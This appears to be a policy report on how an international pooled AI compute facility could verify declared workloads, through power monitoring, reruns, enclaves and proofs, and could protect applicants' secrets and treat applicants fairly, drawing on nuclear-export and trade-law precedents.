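Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, show that longer observation can reveal disguised training. They looked for training's once-a-second rhythm in the power draw of a whole data centre, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes. The strongest disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but when they combined a whole day's evidence, they caught 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small training experiment, training with this disguise required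 93% more computation to produce an equally good model.

If the operator could achieve the same rates for individual jobs, it would get about nine real alarms and ten false ones from the 10,000 jobs. That would be much better than 316, but the evidence is weaker than Rahman and Tajdari's because Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the power readings. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm, and a meter on the whole building would pick up all the approved training too.

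The operator should investigate an alarm rather than end the job immediately. It can first check the job's other readings and its traffic, since a busy inference service should be receiving requests and sending answers, and then ask the user for an explanation. At 15 minutes each, the 316 alarms would take staff 79 hours. If the records and the user's answer do not explain an alarm, the operator should pause the job, save its current state and rerun part of the declared work.

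### Comparing a job with its own recording

The operator knows what it approved, so it can also look for any departure from that. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current an H200 GPU drew during its declared work of idling, reading prompts and generating text. A program learned these patterns and flagged anything that didn't match them. It was given no examples of training, yet it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of declared work.

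An alarm from this method means only that the work is undeclared, and the method also flagged ordinary non-AI computing. That suits a pooled facility, where a user with permission to run a chatbot should not run other undeclared work, including cryptocurrency mining.

The recording has to cover all of the approved work and nothing else. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recording, the program flagged all prompt reading. If training gets into the recording, the program can miss hidden training later. Recordings also go out of date. Using a recording of about four minutes of text generation, the program flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Facility staff should therefore make the recordings themselves over several days, and occasionally run some training to check that the program still flags it.

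The experiment used one small model on one chip. A facility that hosts hundreds of models would need far more recordings, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works with that many. These experiments also tried to separate training from other work, but the university in application A has permission to train. The operator needs to know whether it is training the approved model on the approved data, which none of the experiments tested.

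### Quotas, links and separate halls

Some controls limit what a job can do, so they work even if the operator misjudges what kind of job it is. The weakest is a quota in the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. Application A would get 64 × 48 = 3,072 chip-hours, and the scheduler would end the job when they ran out. The operator can use the project ledger to catch users who split a run into several jobs, but users can still use their quota for unapproved work.

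Limits on the links between chips are stronger, because large training runs depend on fast connections. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two versions. One groups a fixed set of chips into a pod, with fast links inside it and very slow links to the outside. The other sets an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect or how much data they can exchange.

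Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes pods of 72 chips, each with an outside link of one gigabit per second, at least twice what the company thinks a busy inference service needs. Requests would go to pods at random, so that a user could not easily make several pods work together. The company estimates that these limits would make it at least 350 times as expensive to train a model ten times the size of today's largest. A link ten times as fast would reduce that to 35 times. The estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis, and Lucid Computing has not yet built the design or let anyone attack it.

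The design is meant to stop frontier training, but the invented facility's limits are far below that scale. By Lucid Computing's figures, one 72-chip pod could do 10^23 FLOP in four days and 10^24 in 40 days without using the slow link. Smaller pods would help, since a pod of eight H100s would take a year to reach 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation and still has enough memory for application A's 70-billion-parameter model. The facility should therefore use eight-chip pods for inference wherever the model fits, and monitor the larger pods that the biggest models need more closely.

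The operator can go further and keep training and inference in separate halls. In the inference hall, the operator would install and serve the models, and users would only send requests and receive answers. They could not start a training run without breaking into the system. Any sign of training in that hall would be suspicious, so a single power meter for the hall would be much more useful.

This arrangement is inconvenient for some users. Lucid Computing points out that an AI agent could no longer search the web or run code inside the pod, so those tools would have to run elsewhere and send their results back as new requests. Researchers who need to alter a model's code or debug it as it runs would have to work in the training hall, where staff check each job more closely.

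### Rerunning part of a declared job

Repeating some of the work gives better evidence than any meter reading. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this for training. The user saves a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals. The operator picks some pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random, repeats the declared steps from the first of each pair and checks that the result matches the second. For inference, the operator repeats a random sample of requests. Many scientific simulations also save their state as they run, so the operator can check them in the same way as training.

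If a fraction f of the intervals in the record is false and the operator reruns k of them, its chance of finding at least one false interval is about

1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose application B's main run has 1,000 intervals and 5% of them are false. Rerunning 60 intervals would expose the deception 95% of the time and take 6% of the original computation, or a little over two hours on the whole facility. If only one interval were false, the same 60 reruns would have a 6% chance of finding it.

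A dishonest user might also prepare a false record that passes the rerun, for example by joining parts of different training runs. Baker and colleagues suggest running quick tests on every interval to catch this, and randomising the starting weights and the order of the training data to make a false record harder to plan. They warn that these defences have had only limited testing. Honest reruns can also differ slightly from the original, because the result may depend on the type of chip and on random variation in the hardware. A pooled facility can remove the first cause by rerunning the job on the same type of chip.

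Reruns show that the declared work happened, but they don't rule out undeclared work. To check for that, the operator has to add up the declared work and compare the total with what the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 FLOP may involve 1.5 × 10^25. The operator has to know about this repeated work, or a user could cite it as an excuse for extra chip time.

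Power readings do not establish the total amount of computation either, because the energy an operation needs varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster format. The figure fell to 5.9% when they added other restrictions and assumed that the inspector could rerun the declared work.

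Even 5.9% is a lot of computation for a facility with a low cap. At full theoretical speed, the 10,000 chips could do 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. If the same percentage applied to H100s, the meter could not rule out 5 × 10^22 hidden FLOP a day, which would add up to 10^24 in 20 days. The calculation assumes the worst about every unknown, so it does not show that anyone could really hide that much. But the operator should not rely on power readings to enforce the cap.

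### Inspectors and the power to stop a job

All the controls so far depend on the operator being honest. If its staff or the host government wanted to train a secret model, they could switch off the quotas and falsify the readings. The other members therefore need their own inspectors on site. Inspectors can compare the cables with the network plan, look for undeclared wireless equipment, check the seals on meters and order reruns of jobs that the operator did not select. They can also interview staff. Baker and colleagues count interviews and whistleblower programmes among the methods that need the least preparation, though their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how well those people lie.

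Inspecting a pooled facility would be easier than inspecting a company's own data centre. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a tenant, who rents chips, and an owner, who controls all the software on them. An owner could feed an inspector false readings unless the chips had tamper-resistant hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

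Users of a pooled facility control their own programs but not the system underneath, so the operator can read the chips' signals directly. Because it owns the machines, it can also lay out the network, attach current probes, record reference jobs and set chips aside for reruns. An outside inspector would have to negotiate for each of these. The operator can also stop a job without asking anyone.

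Stopping a job is the strongest control because it works on any job, but it also does the most damage when the operator is wrong. If the scheduler automatically shut down every job the classifier flagged, it would stop about 31 legitimate jobs for each hidden training run. A pause does little harm to legitimate training, which can resume from the last snapshot, but a clinic that relies on an inference service may need it immediately. For such services, the operator could first reduce the number of chips or move the account to an eight-chip pod while staff investigate.

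Baker and colleagues suggest that enforcement should need approval from several parties, to prevent abuse. But waiting for several governments to agree would be too slow for a run that finishes in hours. The staff on duty could be allowed to pause any job for a day, but need approval from people outside the operator's staff to suspend it for longer. The operator should also extend the hold on outgoing weights until it has resolved any alarm about the job.

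### Purpose and content

Measurements of a permitted job cannot show what the job is for. The review board approved application C on condition that the laboratory left out its data on how well a virus spreads. If the laboratory put that data back and removed the same amount of other data, the model would have the same number of parameters and tokens. The run would take as long and draw practically the same power, and the classifier would correctly label it as training. Inference has the same problem, since agents that answer farmers' questions and agents that design better training methods can run on the same model and produce similar readings.

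*Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that providers currently cannot verify the details of a job without seeing the customer's code or data. Baker and colleagues list several ways to check data once someone has access to it. A program can test whether the data's statistics fit the declared type, staff can trace a sample to a known public source, or an AI model can read the data and look for anything unexpected. For application C, the most direct check would be to compare the files, just before training starts, with the ones the board approved. This would require the laboratory to let the facility handle its unpublished antibody measurements.

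## Protecting applicants' code, data and model weights

The laboratory behind application C may have spent years measuring how mutations help a virus escape antibodies. If the facility's staff open those files to check them, a staff member could copy the results for a vaccine company in their home country. A start-up would have the same worry about its training code. But an operator that never inspects a project has to take the applicant's word for what it contains.

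Most of the screening needs less access than applicants might fear.

| Step | What the operator must see | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the applicant | Owners, funding, end users | Code, data and weights |
| Counting computation | Parameters, tokens, chip-hours, earlier runs | The content of the data |
| Judging a new training method | The method and its expected gain | Data and weights |
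| Screening a fine-tuning job | A scan of the data, the tuned model's answers | A person reading all the data |
| Review board | Types of data, test results | A copy of the weights |
| Watching the job | Power, traffic and chip readings | Code and data, unless there is an alarm |

Scanning data is the hardest step to reconcile with secrecy, because the result depends on the content. A program can do most of the scanning, so applicants mainly need to trust the machine that runs it.

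### How confidential computing works

A computer can encrypt files on its disk, but it normally decrypts them in memory to work on them, and whoever administers the machine can then read them. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted there too, inside a protected area called an enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an outsider can come to trust one:

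1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it. No software can read the key, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
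4. The chip signs a report that lists the hashes. The report includes a random number from the applicant, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. The applicant compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. If they all match, it sends its data, or the key to its data, through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The applicant also has to know what the hashes stand for. Ideally the software is public and anyone can rebuild it from the source code and get the same hash.

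Whoever hosts the enclave can still switch it off. The operator of a pooled facility could therefore stop a job that it cannot read.

### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares protected and ordinary runs on a server with eight B200 chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the result.

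| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference with well-configured software | 1–3% |
| Inference with standard software | 30–40% |
| Training at 16-bit precision | 10–13% |
| Training at 8-bit precision | 24% |

Protection may slow older chips more than newer ones. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that a single H100 produced 18% to 21% more tokens per second without protection than with it. The paper recommends planning for 15% to 25% spare capacity.

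In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described protected mode as limited to one AI chip at a time, so protecting eight together is progress. But application A would use 64 chips, or eight such servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers, and protected mode blocks the fast direct route that large training runs use for these transfers. If the university group trained only a small addition to the model, it could instead use one server for 16 days, or about 18 with the slowdown. Nobody can tell from these tests how much protection would slow down application B's 10,000 chips.

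Protection also leaves the operator with less information. Asad and Grunseid report that detailed profiling tools turn off in protected mode to prevent leaks. Meters outside the chip still work, but the operator would have to record its reference jobs again in this mode.

### Where enclaves fail

*TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that researchers disclosed two attacks in 2025 that extract secrets from enclaves through a device attached to the machine's memory. A proper fix requires new hardware. Guarded data centres are safer because the attacker needs physical access to the machine. At a shared facility, however, the guards work for the operator or the host state, and the applicant may fear either one. The servers should therefore be kept in sealed cages that open only when staff from at least two member states are present.

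The applicant also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues point out that a cloud provider and a chip maker would have to collude to defeat the protection. Most companies can accept that risk, but a Chinese laboratory using American chips on American soil might not. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one manufacturer's enclaves, explains that a genuine report proves which code loaded, but not that the code is correct. An error in the checking program could therefore leak data even if the hardware worked perfectly.

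Enclaves are therefore good protection against curious staff and rival firms, and weaker protection against the government that controls the building.

### A check that outputs only pass or fail

Suppose the operator wants to confirm that application C's files still leave out the measurements of how well the virus spreads. The operator and the laboratory both read and agree on a checking program. The operator starts it in an enclave, and both sides verify the enclave's signed report. The laboratory then sends its files, and the operator sends its search terms, which it keeps secret so that nobody can word files to avoid them. The program searches the files, outputs "pass" or "fail" and the hash of the files it checked, and erases everything else. The training job must then reject any file with a different hash, or the laboratory could submit clean files for the check and train on others.

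Trask and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model's weights and an outside organisation's secret test questions went into an enclave on one H100, where code could run only after both sides approved it. Their design also lets a party hide sensitive lines of its code if a program confirms that the hidden lines use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

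The pilot did not fully meet that standard. Google could not rewrite all of its code in time, so the evaluators accepted some parts they could not inspect, and Google's own service verified the signed report. Partners may tolerate this, but rival states probably would not. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now limit such tests more than computing costs do. A pooled facility could avoid much of that work by using the same few checking programs for everyone.

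Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information, and twenty of them can distinguish about a million possibilities (2^20). An operator that could keep changing the question could therefore slowly reconstruct a secret. The facility should limit the number of checks and require the applicant's approval for each new one.

False alarms are also a problem, because the operator cannot see why a file failed. The filter for biological threats discussed earlier flags more harmless documents than hazardous ones. The program could send the list of flagged files only to the applicant, who could then remove the files or show them to a reviewer.

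An AI model could read submissions where a list of search terms is too crude. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes running AI reviewers of public grant applications in enclaves. It cites a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of the model and its instructions are approved. If a shared facility did the same, applicants could check that the same AI reviewer assessed everyone, though some would try to mislead it with their code or documents.

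### Proving what a training run did

Rerunning samples of a training job, as described in the previous section, exposes the applicant's code and weights to whoever repeats the work. Scher and Thiergart say that rerunning requires a data centre that all sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Enclaves make this requirement easier to meet.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for customers who suspect that a cloud company has not done the fine-tuning they paid for. At a pooled facility the roles would be reversed, with the applicant holding the secrets and the operator checking. The system divides training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps. It saves the state at the edges of each block and gives the checker only the hashes. After training, the checker picks blocks at random, and an enclave repeats them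 and returns only the verdict. The blocks are small enough for enclaves on ordinary processors, so the AI chips stay free for other work.

Recording the blocks added 11% to 28% to the training time of a model with 14 billion parameters, and 18% to 36% for one with 8 billion. Storage is a bigger problem. The 14-billion-parameter model needed at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. If application A's examples averaged 2,000 tokens, it would have 5 million of them, and the records would fill about 440 terabytes at that rate, or more because its model is larger. The operator could check the run in stages and delete the records after each one, but Jin and colleagues warn that someone cheating could then learn from the early checks how the operator chooses its samples.

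Random checks can still miss cheating that affects very few blocks, such as tampering with a few layers in a single step. Forbidden data is easier to find because it has to enter through the first layers. In one example, 1,401 poisoned examples were spread over at least 22 input blocks, and checking a tenth of all input blocks would find at least one of those 22 blocks 90% of the time. Checking input blocks would suit application C, where the main worry is what the laboratory puts in.

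Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in any chip maker. In a zero-knowledge proof, the applicant's computer produces a short certificate that a declared calculation gave the declared result. Anyone can check the certificate within seconds without seeing the data or weights, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each fine-tuning step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, the three applications would occupy the whole invented facility for the following times.

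| Application | Training alone | Proving every step |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 minutes | 12 days |
| B | 38 hours | 4.3 years |
| C | 4 hours | 6 months |

The figures for B and C are probably too low, because the system that Xia and colleagues cite covers only fine-tuning that leaves most weights fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster method that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step of 2,048 tokens and also ties the proof to approved data and policy rules. Application A would have about 4.9 million such steps, so a single proving machine would still need at least 2.6 years.

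Proving something about the finished model takes much less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the applicant first commits to its weights by publishing a kind of hash. The auditor chooses test passages only after that, and the applicant proves how well those exact weights score on them. For a passage of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. The proof doesn't show how the applicant trained the model. The applicant also sees the test, so the auditor needs new passages each time, whereas an enclave can keep both the test and the weights secret.

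For now, rerunning samples in enclaves is the only one of these methods whose overhead looks manageable for all three applications, but Jin and colleagues tested it on language models of no more than 14 billion parameters. Application C, at 10 billion, is the best fit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates proofs of training as still needing research, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the field's unsolved problems.

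### When a person has to look

Some questions still need human judgment, such as whether a new training method is dangerous. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would log inspectors' access, protect the data against copying and forbid inspectors to take it away. But the technical body that employs the inspectors could still ask for copies of the model, including the finished one, so the ban on taking data away would do little to protect the weights. A pooled facility should test models where they are and not hand over copies.

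A ban on removing devices protects large files, because nobody can memorise 140 gigabytes of weights. But a better optimiser may fit on one page, which a reviewer can memorise. The facility should therefore keep competitors' staff out of such reviews and let as few people as possible see the method.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules. Scher and colleagues borrow its challenge inspections, in which one state can demand an inspection of another at short notice. Under "managed access", the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present, much like a pass-or-fail check. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors about whatever it has hidden. These rules have had little testing in real disputes, because no state requested a challenge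 inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The convention also lets inspectors choose some buildings at random when they cannot see them all. A facility could do the same with files. If 1% of an applicant's 10,000 files broke the conditions, a reviewer who opened 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Staff of the convention's inspectorate sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. Its head can discipline anyone who leaks and, in serious cases, lift their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. The organisation is not liable for its employees' leaks. A pooled facility should accept liability for leaks by its staff, because dismissing an inspector does little for a start-up that has lost its main asset. If a member state arranged the leak, the others could cut its machine time. Proving the state's involvement will be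 difficult, because it can say its own researchers had the same idea.

Dividing duties among staff reduces the temptation to misuse applicants' files. Staff who can read an applicant's data should have no way to send files out, and those who approve outgoing files should not hold the decryption keys. The facility could also split each key into five shares held by different member states, with any three shares needed to unlock a project.

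### A building full of other people's models

*Governing Through the Cloud* lists protecting customers' models from theft as one of a computing provider's main duties. A pooled facility would be an especially attractive target because one break-in might expose the work of hundreds of groups, along with closed models that their developers have never released. Some hosted models could break into computer networks, so an attack might also start inside the facility.

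Over a connection of one gigabit per second, someone could steal the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model in 19 minutes. If an account could send out only one gigabyte a day, which is ample for text answers, the same theft would take 140 days and the operator would have time to notice. Scher and Thiergart also favour keeping weights inside a closely monitored data centre, because it makes the use of a model easier to supervise.

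The facility should encrypt each project with a separate key, so that a stolen key exposes only one project. It should also delete weights that nobody needs any more. For application C, the laboratory should not be able to unlock the weights on its own, because the board's approval depends on the weights staying at the facility.

### Three ways to inspect a job

The members have to decide how much the operator may read.

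| Design | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read everything | Code, data, weights and ideas | Dangers that the reviewers don't recognise, and changes after the review |
| The operator reads only measurements | The size, timing and probable type of the job | Its purpose, its data and well-disguised work |
| Agreed checks run in enclaves | The identity of the software and the results of the checks | Anything the checks don't look for, and tampering with the hardware |

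*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a middle option between measurements and full access. A device would record the hash and time of all traffic in and out of a cluster, and the user would later have to show that the declared jobs account for it. The operator could keep these records for every job without reading the contents. The method is meant to detect undeclared work, not to determine whether the declared work is allowed. The design is still schematic, and Baker and colleagues list suitable network taps among the equipment that has yet to be built or identified.

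No single design suits all three applications. Application A starts from a public model and the group plans to publish the result, so staff can read the leaflets. If the group added patients' records, those should go through an enclave. For application B, the operator could rely on measurements and rerun samples in enclaves, and let two reviewers without competing interests read the training method on site.

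Application C needs the most protection for its data and also the closest inspection. An enclave should check every file against the board's conditions, and two biologists from different countries should open a random sample under managed access. If the laboratory refuses both, the operator should not run the job.

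## Telling a safety refusal from protection of incumbents

Suppose the start-up behind application B has answered the questions about its investor and kept its project within the compute limit. Its model might still help someone attack computer networks, and it would also compete with models that American and Chinese companies already sell. If the facility refuses the job, the start-up will suspect the reviewers of protecting incumbents, the firms and states that already lead in AI, and that suspicion could be correct even if the danger is real.

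Reviewers' motives are hard to establish, and reviewers may not know their own. Someone who has worked with American models for years may honestly find an unfamiliar competitor more worrying. It is easier to check the reviewer's stated reason, the evidence for it, and how the facility handled a similar proposal from an incumbent.

### Two inspectors who can each say no

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, and each can withhold approval or demand changes. The article on training names insufficient access to the data as the one ground on which the technical body may deny a run, but it doesn't limit the inspectors' reasons. Application B exceeds the threshold by a factor of 54, so a single inspector could stop it or insist on a change that makes the model worse.

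The technical body would be a weak counterweight because the United States and China appoint its head, can recall that person at any time, and pay the body's regular budget.

Neither country trusts the other, which is a good reason for the double veto. An American inspector whom others could outvote would not reassure Washington, so the veto may be necessary to get both countries to sign. But it also lets each of them block competitors from any country.

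The cap itself also favours the leaders. They would have to stop training larger models, but they could keep selling their existing models, some of which probably took more than 1,000 times as much computation as application B. The start-up could not catch up even if every reviewer treated it fairly. The members accept that disadvantage when they sign the treaty, but they do not agree to extra refusals that keep competitors further behind.

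### Disputes over nuclear technology

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises every member's "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination. Members may also exchange equipment, materials and scientific information. In return, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. A compute cap combined with a shared facility would be a similar bargain.

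The main exporters of nuclear technology use the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they will sell and on what terms. They formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Many developing states object that the group has added conditions that are not in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that these conditions protect the exporters' commercial lead. The suppliers answer that Article IV of the treaty covers only peaceful use and does not oblige anyone to sell a particular technology, such as uranium enrichment, which can also make material for bombs.

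In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the rule that importers must accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. India could then import reactors and fuel without the inspections that most treaty members had to accept. Supporters argued that the deal would bring more Indian reactors under inspection, but the exemption made it harder to explain the group's other refusals by the danger of proliferation alone.

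If suppliers turn a state away, it has even fewer alternatives in AI than in nuclear technology. Belfield points out that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has tried to treat its members alike. Its technical cooperation programme provides equipment, training and fellowships for work such as controlling insect pests or developing better crops. The official in charge said that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in the programme, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009).

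GAO found that the United States could not screen the programme properly. Between 1998 and 2006, the US energy department and its laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposed projects to see whether they might help someone build nuclear weapons. For 1,519 of them, or 97%, the reviewers saw only the title. They flagged 43 projects, and the agency approved 34 of those. The State Department could document its response to the reviewers' concerns in only one case. GAO could not judge the agency's own screening because the agency restricted access to the records. However, in 2011 GAO told Congress that the vast majority of projects had not involved sensitive material or technology.

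GAO also objected to who received the help. Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism, got more than $55 million between 1997 and 2007. This criticism is weaker on safety grounds, because listing a country as a sponsor of terrorism does not make a project to control insect pests there more dangerous.

The agency did refuse to support a heavy-water reactor that Iran wanted to build near Arak. Iran said in 2006 that the reactor would make medical isotopes, but the United States and other members objected that it could also produce plutonium for weapons. That refusal is easier to defend than a ban on Iranian projects would be, because the objection would apply to the same reactor in any country and other kinds of reactor can make medical isotopes.

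To treat states equally, a pooled facility needs detailed information about projects. If reviewers knew only that an application was for "a general-purpose language model", they would have to approve every such model or decide by nationality.

### The Australia Group

A similar argument has gone on for decades over chemicals and biological equipment. The Australia Group, an informal association of exporting states, began meeting in 1985 after Iraq made chemical weapons with ingredients bought through ordinary trade. Its members agree on lists of goods that need an export licence. Iran, Cuba and other states have complained that these controls conflict with the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, which both commit their members to open trade and scientific exchange for peaceful purposes.

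In 1992, while states were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Australia Group's members promised to review their export controls with the aim of lifting them for states that fully complied with the convention. They kept the controls after it took effect. They maintain that licensing rarely blocks legitimate trade and that the chemical and biological weapons conventions also forbid them to help anyone build weapons. No independent body decides whether the members or their critics are right. India was one of the critics but joined the group in 2018, which suggests that its objection was partly to having no say in what the group controls.

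Members of the Australia Group tell each other about the exports they refuse, and they consult before approving a sale that another member has turned down. This stops a weapons buyer from trying the next country. But if one state refuses a sale to protect its own industry, the practice can spread that refusal to the others. A pooled facility that shared its refusals with national computing centres should pass on the evidence too, so that each centre can judge it.

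### What a compute board could borrow from trade law

Governments often cite health or safety to justify import restrictions that also help local producers. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has had to decide which of these justifications are genuine. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows measures that protect health, among other aims. But a state may not use them for "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in the same situation, or as a "disguised restriction" on trade.

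In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest court, ruled against how the United States applied its ban on shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles. The judges accepted that the United States could protect turtles. But it had given countries around the Caribbean three years to adapt and the Asian countries that complained only four months. It had also turned countries down without giving them written reasons or a chance to respond. The United States changed its procedure, and in 2001 the judges let the ban stand.

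In 2007 the judges considered a Brazilian ban on imports of retreaded tyres, which soon become waste in which mosquitoes breed. They agreed that the ban protected health, but objected that Brazil had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc, whose tyres were just as harmful. A compute board would face the same objection if it followed the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, which recommends higher compute ceilings for allied countries. An alliance may be a reason to trust a user more, but it does not make the user's model less dangerous. The United States and China would also never agree on who counts as an ally.

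The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health has a stricter rule about consistency. A state that demands very different levels of protection against comparable risks has to justify the difference if it restricts trade. Australia lost a case on this point in 1998. It had banned uncooked Canadian salmon to keep out fish diseases, but it let in herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which were at least as risky. The judges noticed other warning signs. A draft of the government's risk report had favoured letting the salmon in under conditions, but the final version recommended a ban. Australia also did little to control the movement of salmon within its borders.

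When the science is unsettled, the same agreement lets a state restrict a product provisionally, but the state must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. A similar rule would suit AI models, whose abilities are hard to predict before training.

Security is harder for outsiders to judge. Article XXI lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, including during a war or another emergency in international relations. Russia relied on this clause when it restricted Ukrainian goods travelling through its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and argued that no panel could review its decision. In 2019 the WTO panel disagreed, holding that panels decide whether an emergency exists. A state defines its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and the measure must have at least a plausible connection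 to those interests. Russia still won the case, because its conflict with Ukraine clearly was an emergency.

A state can still fail this lenient test. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but saw no plausible connection between the emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that pirated Qatari sports broadcasts. In 2022 another panel rejected the security defence of American steel and aluminium tariffs because it found no emergency serious enough to justify them. The United States refused to accept the ruling and appealed to the Appellate Body, which no longer had judges to hear the case. Legal tests therefore might not restrain a leading power that is willing to ignore the result.

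These rules would not automatically apply to a pooled facility, so its members would have to write their own versions.

| Rule in trade law | Version for the facility | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No disguised restriction | Refuse only for dangers on a published list, with written reasons | A reviewer can attach a listed danger to almost any general-purpose model |
| Consistent treatment of similar risks | Compare each refusal with projects that the facility has approved | Few AI projects are closely alike |
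| No stricter than necessary | Consider conditions before refusing | Some conditions are hard to enforce |
| Provisional measures | Give refusals based on weak evidence an expiry date | A new test may take longer than the applicant can wait |
| Plausible connection to security | A state may keep secrets but must name the harm and link it to the project | The best evidence may be classified |

The facility's rules should not require an emergency before it can refuse a workload, because a model that helps people make biological weapons is dangerous in peacetime too. The published list of grounds for refusal can limit refusals instead, by covering weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system and evasion of the cap, and leaving out competitiveness.

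If the facility once approved a dangerous project from a leading firm, that mistake should not entitle the start-up to the same approval. The board could instead restore equal treatment by tightening the conditions on the incumbent's model.

### The argument over regulatory capture

The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* describes regulatory capture as a dominant company shaping rules to protect incumbents rather than the public. American critics accuse Anthropic of attempting this. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law with risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside AI companies and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. The law would also let the government block training runs. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's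 science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture. Sacks argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while companies that make many small custom models cannot.

Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on start-ups. At $4 per chip-hour, application B's main run would cost about $1.5 million. If the safety checks cost $200,000, they would add 13% to the start-up's bill, but only 0.04% to the cost of a $500 million run. A pooled facility can avoid this disparity by paying for the checks from its common budget.

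Sacks also predicts long queues for testing and approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). The DMV is the American motor-vehicle office, known for its queues. He would rather rely on product liability, meaning lawsuits after a product does harm (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability would be a poor substitute for screening at a pooled facility, because a court cannot recall a model's weights and a start-up with $1.5 million of computing could not pay for the damage from a major cyberattack.

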